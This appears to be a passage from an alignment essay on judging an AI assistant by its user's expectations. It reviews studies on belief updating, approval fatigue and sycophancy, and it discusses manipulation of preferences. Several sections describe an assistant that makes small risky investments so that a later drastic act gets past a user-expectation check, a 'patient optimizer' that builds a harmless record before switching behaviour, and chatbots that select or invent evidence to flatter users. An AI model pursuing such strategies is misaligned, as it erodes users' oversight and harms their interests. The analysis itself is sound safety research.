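The second slope is calculated only from ratings that changed, so Biswas and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they revise their beliefs. They also warn that a belief may have changed even if the rating didn't, since people may round their answers or not bother to report small changes.

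A hypothetical participant shows how much rounding could hide. Suppose this person starts at 50%, treats that belief as worth ten observations, and rates the AI only in multiples of ten. If the AI then answers nine questions correctly in a row, the person's belief rises after each answer and reaches 74%. But their rating changes after only two of the nine answers, going from 50 to 60 after the second and to 70 after the fifth. Each change is ten points, while the belief rose by only about four points after the second answer and two after the fifth.

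Whether a rating changed depended mostly on how surprising the result was. Other things being equal, the odds of a change were nearly four times as high for a result the participant had thought impossible as for one they had thought certain. When a rating did change, it moved about two points further for every ten extra points of surprise. Participants' confidence, knowledge of AI and general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings would stay the same throughout a task.

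### Which of the modelled users people resemble

Biswas and colleagues also fitted 13 rules, each of which generates a complete sequence of ratings, and recorded which rule best described each person's ratings on each task. They could do this for 656 sequences. Several of the rules correspond to users in the drift models.

| Best-fitting rule | Closest user in the drift models | Share of sequences |
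|---|---|---|
| Ratings never change | Never updates | 35.5% |
| One weight for good news and another for bad | Gives the latest result a fixed weight, with two weights instead of one | 26.1% |
| Bayesian belief, reported only after a large enough change | Averages everything, but reports in jumps | 5.0% |
| One fixed weight for the latest result | Gives the latest result a fixed weight | 4.3% |
| Bayesian belief, reported exactly | Averages everything | 0.9% |

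Eight other rules accounted for the remaining 28%. The scoring method penalises complicated rules, but that can't be why the exact Bayesian rule did so badly, because neither it nor the never-changing rule has any adjustable parameters.

If people learn as the second row of the table describes, that is a problem for the step test, because expectations drift much faster with fixed weights than with averaging. But ten trials are too few to be sure how people learn. When Biswas and colleagues generated artificial sequences from known rules, their method identified the correct rule 60% of the time when expectations never changed, 40% when the rule had two weights, and only 4% when the rule rounded its answers. Some people who seem never to update may therefore be updating and rounding.

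Some of the participants whose ratings never moved in thirty trials probably failed to learn. The group had seen results as surprising, on average, as everyone else had. By the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others.

This variety would be a problem for an assistant that estimates its user's credences by assuming the user is Bayesian. After two borderline investments, the household's assistant would calculate that the drastic act now passes the step test, but a user who had not updated would find the act as surprising as on the first day.

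Asking the user would help only if their answers kept up with their beliefs. Suppose the household's user changes their answer only when their belief has moved at least ten percentage points from their last answer. The first borderline act raises their credence in the bold strategy from 1% to 8.3%, but they still answer 1%, so anyone asking them would see no change. The second raises it to 45%, which they report. The drastic act passes just as early as it would with a user who reports every change.

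These participants judged how often an AI gives right answers. A user can become more confident that an assistant is competent without expecting it to take larger risks, so the results are only indirect evidence about the kind of drift in the household. The results also don't show a general increase in trust, since the average rating fell by about five points over a task.

### What people approve

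Many AI products ask users for permission rather than a forecast. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how closely people check permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text was different.

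The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain this fall, but so could a change in what the testers expected. If a tester begins by expecting one prompt in ten to be dangerous, and this expectation carries the weight of ten observations, then after fifty harmless prompts the averaging rule lowers it to one in sixty. A tester who then reads less closely may be making sensible use of their time, even if they aren't tired. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the number of prompts a person has seen affects both their fatigue and their expectations. A later experiment could separate them by testing the effects of a rest break, which should make testers less tired without changing what they expect, and of a truthful warning that a dangerous command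 is coming, which should change what they expect without making them less tired.

Under either explanation, human approval conflicts with the step test. In the model, a run of harmless actions makes a Bayesian user less likely to expect a dangerous one, but Anthropic's testers became less likely to block a dangerous command after a long harmless run. An assistant that treated its user's clicks as evidence of what the user expects would therefore get the wrong answer in this situation. Cohen and colleagues' patient optimizer exploits the same situation by building up a harmless record and then switching its behavior.

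There are reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that human review works badly, because it was assessing its own product and used the result to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check.

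In real use, people seem to look more closely at some requests than at others. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a piece of work. A plan covers a whole series of actions, so users can judge where the series leads. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

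Many users have also stopped answering permission prompts one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allowed any shell command, and many others did so in practice. A standing rule prolongs the influence of earlier experience, because the user no longer sees later requests that might have changed their mind.

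### How much people delegate

Ten trials, or one session in a test environment, is little experience compared with that of regular users. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. The company's usage records can show the effects of longer experience, though without the control of an experiment.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users do so in over 40%. The share rises gradually, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

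There are other possible reasons for the rise. Anthropic points out that the default setting required manual approval, so some people may have needed time to set the product up as they had always wanted it. Heavy users may also have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the article appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

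Some of the extra trust may also have been a correct response to improvements in the agent. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise, from approving each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

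The interruption figures don't measure how well experienced users monitor Claude. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions. An interruption also comes too late if Claude has already taken an irreversible action.

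In these records, the longest turns come closest to showing a limit that rises over time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Newcomers bring their own expectations, so the figure for all users can fall even if every existing user is becoming more permissive.

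People can also hand over decisions they believe they are making themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' prior preferences can't explain such close agreement. The experiment didn't measure whether deference grows with experience, but it suggests that an assistant may shape what its user wants as well as what the user expects. If so, the user's approval of the result is weak evidence that the assistant did what the user would have chosen alone.

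### Reactions to repeated errors

Surprise also shows in people's faces and voices. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot", played by a human actor in mirrored sunglasses, as it sorted twelve items of clothing into baskets. For 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately mishandled six items, often by dropping them in the wrong basket.

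Participants usually reacted more strongly to the first error than to the last. One of them laughed, smiled and leaned towards the robot at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues suggest that this may indicate acceptance or resignation. Some participants instead grew frustrated and raised their voices. The study didn't measure how quickly reactions faded, so it can't provide a value for the discount $\gamma$ that Kulkarni and colleagues assumed for repeated surprise.

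Anthropic's approval experiment can be compared very roughly with that discount. If the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from 17% to 5% over fifty prompts at a constant rate, it fell by about 2.4% per prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues assumed that surprise fades by 10% per visit. At that rate, the share blocked would have fallen below 0.1% after fifty prompts. But attention to routine prompts may not fade the same way as surprise at one odd action.

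Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, studied a robot arm that made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. Anyone could order, and the robot sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to put a cup under the machine. The researchers recorded 49 people and 43 errors, and 42 of the errors drew a visible or audible reaction.

Seven people came back and started further interactions. Three of them disengaged on later visits, for example by looking at their phones or walking away while the robot worked. Three reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said, "Oh it worked this time." These people had come to expect the error and were surprised when the robot succeeded, as the model predicts. They wanted coffee without a cup no more than before, but a step test based on their expectations would have permitted that error more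 readily after each occurrence.

Seven people is a very small sample. In the same study, reactions sometimes grew instead of fading. When the robot failed to recover from an error at once, one mistake could lead to another. In one session it dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it anyway and brewed plain hot water. The initial reaction was "Oh no", and a later one fully explained why no coffee would come out. Of 22 errors that the robot didn't recover from at once, 14 drew further reactions as the consequences unfolded, and in nine of those 14 cases the later reactions were more explicit. People kept noticing as things got worse, at least when each step happened in front of them within a few minutes and they were waiting for the result.

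### Small steps and sudden jumps

In the household example, the user comes to expect the drastic act because smaller risks came first. An experiment could test this by bringing two groups of people to the same final action, one through small steps and the other in a single jump. Gino and Bazerman (2009) used this design in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* to study how people oversee other people, but their result now has little credibility.

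In the first of four studies by Gino and Bazerman, 76 participants saw pictures of a jar containing about 10 dollars in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They earned more by approving a higher estimate, but risked a penalty if a random check found it more than 10% off. One group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached 14 dollars. The other group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to 14 dollars. The researchers reported that, over the last six rounds, the first group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the second group 24%. In a second study, with 74 participants, the figures were 43% and 12%.

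Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers. He never had access to the raw data for any of the four studies. The percentages therefore shouldn't count as evidence that people accept misconduct more readily when it grows in small steps.

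Research on people's own dishonesty is also inconclusive. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports on four experiments that cast doubt on the idea that dishonesty grows gradually. In any case, these experiments concern people's own choices, whereas the household's user is judging someone else's.

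Gino and Bazerman proposed that observers fail to notice gradual change. The household example relies on a different mechanism, because its user notices every investment and learns from it. The step test would therefore have the same problem even if people were very good at noticing gradual change.

### A direct test of escalation

None of these studies involves an assistant whose unrequested actions become steadily larger, but they do suggest that real users' expectations change less regularly than the model assumes. Expectations can shift towards conduct that people dislike, as they did for some of the coffee robot's customers, but the belief ratings suggest that such shifts are uneven and that some people's expectations hardly change. Real users' expectations would therefore probably change in jumps and vary a great deal from person to person. The studies don't provide a reliable estimate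 of how fast this would happen.

A direct test could give participants a simulated household budget managed by an assistant. For one group, the assistant would make two borderline investments before proposing to move most of the savings into a speculative fund. For the other, it would leave the money in savings twice and then make the same proposal. Before every action, participants would estimate how likely various actions were, including the move into the speculative fund. When the assistant proposed that move, they would also accept or reject it.

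For participants who began with the beliefs in the household example, the Bayesian model predicts that the drastic act would be given a probability of about 40% after two borderline investments and about one in 9,000 after two acts of restraint. A user who never updates would give it 0.9% in both cases. Real participants would start with their own beliefs, so the researchers would have to ask for them at the outset and work out the model's predictions for each person separately.

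Researchers would need to ask about expectation and acceptance separately because either could change without the other. If the first group came to expect the drastic act but still refused it, the step test would permit something people reject, as in the household example. If they accepted it while still calling it very unlikely, the weakness would be in human approval, and a step test based on their stated expectations would have blocked the act. Researchers would also need to spread some sessions over weeks, because an effect that appears within an hour and disappears after a night's sleep is more likely to be fatigue than a change in what people expect.

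## Whose expectations should count: the original, the current or the uninfluenced user's

If users' expectations change, even unevenly, a designer has to decide which expectations an assistant should be judged by. The step test uses the user's current beliefs. There is a serious argument that these are the only sensible choice, even though using them has so far looked like the test's weakness.

### What the original user already agreed to

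A coherent Bayesian user's current beliefs are their original beliefs conditioned on what they have seen. Before the household's assistant had done anything, the user gave a probability of 0.018 to two borderline investments in a row, and 0.00729 to two borderline investments followed by the drastic act of putting the savings into the speculative fund. If asked then how likely the drastic act would be after two borderline investments, the user would have answered 0.00729/0.018, or 0.405. The user reaches the same figure after seeing the assistant make those two investments. The original user and the current user agree about what to expect after every possible history, so there seems to be no disagreement that appealing from one to the other could settle.

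Never updating the user's expectations also causes problems. Suppose the user gives a 1% credence to a strategy that switches the family to cheaper insurance whenever it can, and thinks no other strategy would do so. The first switch fails the step test, so the assistant asks and the user agrees. A user who never updates would be just as surprised by the twenty-first good switch as by the first, so the assistant would have to ask every time.

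In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, called Reflection, that tells people to treat their future selves as experts. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

$$C_0(A \mid C_1(A) = r) = r,$$

where $C_0$ is a person's credence now and $C_1$ their credence later. In words: on the supposition that you will come to give $A$ a credence of $r$, you should give it $r$ already. It follows that your credence now equals the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

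The household's user obeys the principle. The user gives a 10.8% chance that the assistant's next decision will be a borderline act, which would raise their credence in boldness to 0.083, and an 89.2% chance that it will be restraint, which would lower it to 0.0011. The average is 0.01, the user's current credence, so the user expects no drift. If the assistant faced only borderline decisions forever, the user would put the chance of ever reaching a credence of 0.45 at only 2.2%. Bold assistants, which are certain to reach it eventually, account for 1 percentage point of this, and cautious ones that reach it by chance account for the rest. But the 2.2% is an average over all the assistants the user might have, so it should not much reassure a family whose assistant is in fact bold.

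Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the user now thinks the drastic act would have only a 1% chance even if they came to give it 40%. They would now sell, for 1 dollar, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the act happens, with the sale void unless their credence reaches 40%. If it does, they would buy the ticket back for 40 dollars and be 39 dollars down. If they think there is a 2% chance of their credence reaching 40%, they would also pay 78 cents now for a bet that pays 39 dollars if it does. With both bets, they lose 78 cents whatever happens.

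Philosophers soon found exceptions. In one that Briggs discusses, you know you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident that you can fly, which is no reason to believe it now. In another, you eat spaghetti tonight but know that you will forget it and later think there is only a 10% chance that you did. The case closest to an AI assistant's situation involves Persi, an eloquent magician. You are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed, but you know that if he reports heads you will believe him completely. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgment. He also offered a new defence that didn't rely on Dutch books.

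Briggs keeps the principle for people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that their evidence will be true. For everyone else there is a correction,

$$C_0(A \mid C_1(A) = r) = r - D_r,$$

where $D_r$ is how far the person expects $r$ to exceed what their evidence will justify. In Persi's case it is 0.05, so on the supposition that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident. Suppose the household's user imagines becoming 90% confident that the speculative fund is safe. They think this is equally likely to come from sound evidence, which would justify the 90%, or from salesmanship, which would justify only 20%. Then $D_r$ is 0.35, and the prospect of their future confidence should make them only 55% confident. Briggs also argues that the Dutch book against someone who makes this correction reveals self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence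 and sometimes no fault at all.

None of these exceptions covers the basic household example, because the investments really happened and the user updates on them correctly. If current beliefs are still the wrong standard, the reason can't be that the user reasoned badly.

### When the assistant chooses the evidence

One objection to judging the assistant by the user's current expectations is that the assistant picked the evidence by which the user now judges it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how much this can harm a user who reasons perfectly. In each round of a conversation, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells the user about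 one of them. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the user's stated opinion, even if it must invent evidence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who began undecided. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. When the user assumed the bot was impartial, this almost never happened if the bot really was impartial, but it happened in half of all conversations if every reply was sycophantic. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly.

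They then restricted the bot to true reports. The rate fell, but it still rose with sycophancy. True reports can mislead this user because the bot chooses which evidence to report. A single piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, but the chance that at least one of two does is 64%, and in those cases the bot can honestly agree with a mistaken user. Once the user is more than about 71% confident of the falsehood, a bot that always selects evidence this way will, on average, make them more confident of it.

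The bot in this model has no preference about which answer the user ends up with, and it selects only to please them in the current round. A short-sighted assistant could therefore do the same thing, even though it has no incentive to build a reputation.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a correct model of how the bot chooses what to say, so the user only had to work out how sycophantic it was. This user fell into error much less often. When the bot could fabricate, the error rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline at 10% to 50% sycophancy, but it declined from 60% upwards because the flattery became easy to spot. When the bot had to be truthful, the error rate was above the baseline from 20% upwards. The truthful bot misled this user more often than the fabricating one did. They suspect this is because selection among true facts is harder to detect.

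The averaging property behind Reflection also gives a guarantee to a user who models the selection correctly. If they start undecided, they will become 99% confident of a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. The risk can exceed this at some degrees only if it is lower at others. A user with a wrong model has no such guarantee, and the 50% rate shows how large the risk can be.

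Selecting what someone sees can still benefit the selector, even when that person knows exactly how the selection works. Chandra and colleagues compare their result with Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works and correctly believing that each convicted defendant is as likely to be innocent as guilty. A step test also has a threshold, and an assistant only needs to bring its user just past it.

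Knowing about the problem may help real people less than it helps the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues cite two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who formed delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept talking to it. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, calls the simulated person a "perfect user" and takes the result to show how much drift remains without emotion or unclear goals. The label only partly fits the simulated user who believes the bot is impartial, because that user reasons perfectly but from a false assumption.

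How far this applies to the household depends on what the user is learning about. An assistant that makes two borderline investments has chosen the evidence about itself, but if it really is bold, the user's suspicion is correct and the assistant hasn't misled anyone. Selection does mislead if the user has never considered a strategy that behaves well until the stakes are high, or if the assistant also reports on the investments and mentions mainly those that rose. In those cases the user's current beliefs are worse than a Bayesian's should be, and a designer has good reason to distrust them. But an openly bold assistant gets the drastic act through the step test without misleading anyone, so the objection to selected evidence can't be the whole answer.

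### Expecting is not permitting

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. In her account, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. The two kinds of expectation can differ. Someone who finds that most colleagues arrive late for meetings will expect them to be late next week, but may still believe that everyone thinks people should be on time.

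The credences in the step test are empirical expectations, and Bayes' rule updates them regardless of whether the user wants an act or would allow it. Suppose the user would agree to the drastic act only if they thought the speculative fund had at least a 95% chance of keeping its value, and they now put that chance at 30%. If neither strategy takes account of how good the fund is, the user learns nothing about the fund from two borderline investments. Their probability for the drastic act rises from 0.009 to 0.405, but the chance they give the fund of keeping its value stays at 30%. They have learned that the assistant is bold, but they haven't authorized anything. Similarly, a parent who discovers that a teenager takes the car without asking comes to expect it, and may hide the keys to prevent it.

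The problem gets worse when the user is better informed. A user who knew for certain that the assistant was bold would give the drastic act a probability of 0.9. If the step test used the beliefs of a perfectly informed user, it would permit anything the assistant was at all likely to do and stop only its rarest acts. The test protects the household at the start largely because the user is wrong about what kind of assistant they have.

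A user's silence can amount to permission if the user noticed what the assistant did, had an easy way to object, and knew the assistant would treat silence as a yes. If an assistant orders the same groceries every Friday and the user sees the receipts but never objects, it would be odd to call the next order unauthorized. A defender of current beliefs could argue that the household's user consented in the same way, because they saw two risky investments and could have complained or switched the assistant off, but did neither. Even if those conditions were met, the user's silence would permit only the kind of act they let pass. They have never had the chance to object to a drastic act, because the assistant hasn't taken one.

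A more troublesome objection is that normative expectations can drift too. People often take what is common as a guide to what is acceptable, so a user who has watched an assistant make risky investments for a year may come to think that assistants ought to make them. Separating permission from prediction means that the assistant isn't permitted to do something merely because the user suspects it will, but the assistant can still change what the user approves of. The separation also gives up much of what made surprise attractive as a standard, since a designer can estimate a user's predictions from experience but has to find out what the user would permit in some other way.

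### The user who rejected the destination

The original user might also object that they never agreed to this outcome, even if they would have accepted each step. But a probability of 0.009 isn't a rejection. The user also gave a low probability to the assistant saving the family a fortune on its mortgage, and would be delighted if it did. The objection makes more sense when applied to the rule, because the user agreed to the conditional forecast of 0.405 but not to its use as permission. They would surely have refused if asked at the outset to approve a test that would let the savings go into a speculative fund so long as two smaller gambles came first.

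So the designer needs a way to decide which version of a person should have authority over an assistant that is changing that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this question for preferences. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys her original request, it overrides her current instructions. If it obeys her current instructions, training it to satisfy her gives it an incentive to ease her worries about her health, because she will then be easier to satisfy.

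Carroll and colleagues model the person as having a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge the assistant's actions, including beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. In their simplest case, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100, but once converted he scores each further step of conspiracy content at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

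They compare eight objectives. Six of them differ in whose judgment counts, and each of those has a rough counterpart for expectations. The table applies these counterparts to the household after two borderline investments, with the usual threshold of 0.1.

| Reference beliefs | Counterpart in Carroll and colleagues | Probability of the drastic act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Initial reward | 0.009, fails | Welcome novelties need permission every time |
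| Current | Real-time reward | 0.405, passes | Earlier acts help to set the standard for later ones |
| The user's beliefs after the act | Final reward | 0.9, passes | Doing something is enough to make it expected |
| Those of a user who knows the assistant is bold | Privileged reward | 0.9, passes | The standard permits whatever the assistant tends to do |
| Those of a user who saw the assistant hold back twice | Natural shifts reward | 0.0001, fails | Someone has to decide what "without influence" means |
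| Every set of beliefs the user could have reached | Unambiguous desirability | Close to 0 at the lowest, fails | The assistant can never earn more freedom |

The last row adapts a proposal by Carroll and colleagues that an assistant may follow a policy only if every self the person could become prefers it to the assistant doing nothing. For the household, this would permit the borderline act, which never falls below 0.1 whatever the user believes, and forbid the drastic one. But it would also forbid the insurance switch forever, because the user might have come to hold beliefs that made the switch surprising.

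The two remaining objectives still use the person's current judgments but restrict the assistant. One lets it look only one step ahead. The other bars it from changing how the person develops, which left doing nothing as the only option in most of the examples. Applying this second restriction to beliefs would be even stricter, because an assistant that may not affect what its user thinks of it can do only things that would be equally likely under every strategy, such as picking a random reference number for a bank transfer.

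Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influencing the person in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They add that the same mathematics can describe a good change or a bad one. If the story about Bob were about education, with the numbers unchanged, most people would want the assistant to influence him.

### Where beliefs differ from preferences

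The analogy between preferences and expectations holds for incentives. Judging an assistant by what its user currently likes or expects rewards it for changing what the user likes or expects. Both cases also pose the same dilemma between a standard the assistant can influence and one that never updates.

In other respects, beliefs are easier to deal with than preferences. Whether the household's assistant is bold is a matter of fact, and the user knows more about it after watching the assistant for a month than when installing it. No comparable fact settles whether Bob's new taste is a mistake. A user who updates by Bayes' rule also endorses in advance the beliefs they will come to hold, but no such rule governs changes in preferences. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. A coherent Bayesian can't disagree with their later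 beliefs in this way. A designer who discards the user's current beliefs therefore loses knowledge, while one who discards current preferences may only be favoring one version of the user over another.

But a user's wanting something now is a reason to provide it, and merely predicting it is not. People usually have some reason to want what they want, so Alice's current request for fast food counts at least somewhat in its favour, whereas the user's fear that the drastic act is coming does not count in favour of that act.

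The idea of an uninfluenced user also works less well for beliefs than for tastes. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an assistant that does nothing. People's tastes in food or politics would develop in some way without an assistant, so the comparison makes sense, even if it is hard to carry out. But beliefs about an assistant come mostly from watching it. If the uninfluenced user sees nothing at all, they have the original user's beliefs, updated only by outside news. If they see the assistant leave the money in savings twice, its inaction gives them evidence that it is cautious, and they expect the drastic act even less than they did at the start.

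This suggests using different beliefs for different purposes. The user should rely on current beliefs, corrected for any selection, to forecast what an assistant will do and to decide whether to keep it. When the question is what the assistant may do, the user's predictions are a substitute for permission, no matter when they were made. The original predictions are a safer substitute only because they were formed before the assistant could affect them.

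### Removing the reason to influence

A designer could keep the standard and try to remove the assistant's incentive to change it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants from it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. They train an agent only on the effects its actions have on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

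They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The modified agent calculates as if the person will stay there whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short way.

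The household's far-sighted assistant similarly planned to lose two points on borderline investments so that the step test would permit the drastic act. If the designer treats the user's beliefs as delicate and evaluates each plan as if those beliefs stayed as they are, the drastic act remains forbidden throughout the calculation. The plan then scores −2, so the assistant leaves the money in savings.

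Like short-sightedness, though, this method doesn't stop the assistant from making borderline investments that are worthwhile in themselves. After two of them, the calculation starts from the user's new beliefs, which permit the drastic act, so the assistant carries it out. The method removes the assistant's motive to shift the user's beliefs, but it doesn't prevent them from shifting by accident, as in the example of the person who fell into the river.

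Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they think stability is hard to prove. They tested the method in a simulation in which recommendation systems learned what ten types of user liked. Systems that used the method changed users' preferences more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

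The method also requires an estimate of how the user's beliefs would have developed under the default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer simulate a trusted policy, write down a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part fixed at its present value. The first is the most principled, but it needs a good model of the whole system. Experiments alone can't supply the estimate, except for effects a single step ahead, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the assistant's influence.

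### A reasonable expectation of privacy

American courts have faced a version of this problem. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, whether police surveillance counts as a search has depended on whether it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If the standard is what people expect, the government's conduct can affect the standard meant to limit that conduct.

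The Supreme Court raised this worry in *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979. The police had used a pen register, which records the numbers dialled from a telephone, without a warrant. As the National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age* recounts, the Court allowed this, partly because it doubted that people expect the numbers they dial to be private. But in a footnote the Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant, after which people might stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that expectations "conditioned" in this way (empirical expectations, in Bicchieri's terms) could play no meaningful role, and that "a normative inquiry would be proper".

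Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, write that if expectations simply followed government conduct, a strategic government could "move incrementally and publicize what it is doing". The household's drift is close to this. Kugler and Strahilevitz also mention the mosaic theory, under which a court judges a series of police actions together and may call the whole series a search even if no single action was one. This theory differs from the usual approach much as a whole-path test differs from a step test.

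Many judges and scholars had assumed that expectations follow the law, but Kugler and Strahilevitz found that nobody had tested this. They did so using *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 25 June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The ruling suited a test because it was clear, surprising and widely reported. They surveyed American adults two weeks before the ruling and one week, one year and two years after it, using a new sample each time.

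Participants imagined an arrest for either cocaine possession or attempted murder, then considered eight searches of the arrested person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in the car. For each search, they said whether the arrested person would reasonably expect it and whether the police could do it without a warrant. The table shows the answers about phones, where higher numbers mean more privacy.

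| Survey | Participants | Expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | Share of searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the 40% of participants who had heard of it, and within a year they had returned to their original level. Answers about physical searches, which the ruling didn't affect, never changed significantly. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that people's expectations of privacy are hard to change, and that a court could measure them without just measuring the effect of its own last decision.

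The study is good evidence against the fear that one announcement can reset what people expect. It is weaker evidence about how an assistant might change its user's expectations, because most participants had never been arrested and any reaction they had was to news, while the household's user watches every investment. The ruling also gave people more privacy, whereas the worry in *Smith* was about expectations falling, and people might respond differently to a loss.

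Kugler and Strahilevitz also distinguish the quick effect they tested from a weaker version of the worry, in which expectations change over decades as new police practices become part of ordinary life. Their surveys couldn't test that version because they covered only two years. Some other answers did change in that time. When participants were asked whether police use of webcams would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, their average answer across the four surveys went from 4.03 out of 5 to 4.02, 3.87 and then 3.75. Answers about facial recognition fell from 2.67 to 2.47. *Riley* concerned neither technology, and the surveys can't show what caused the decline.

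## Ways to bound the drift, and what each costs

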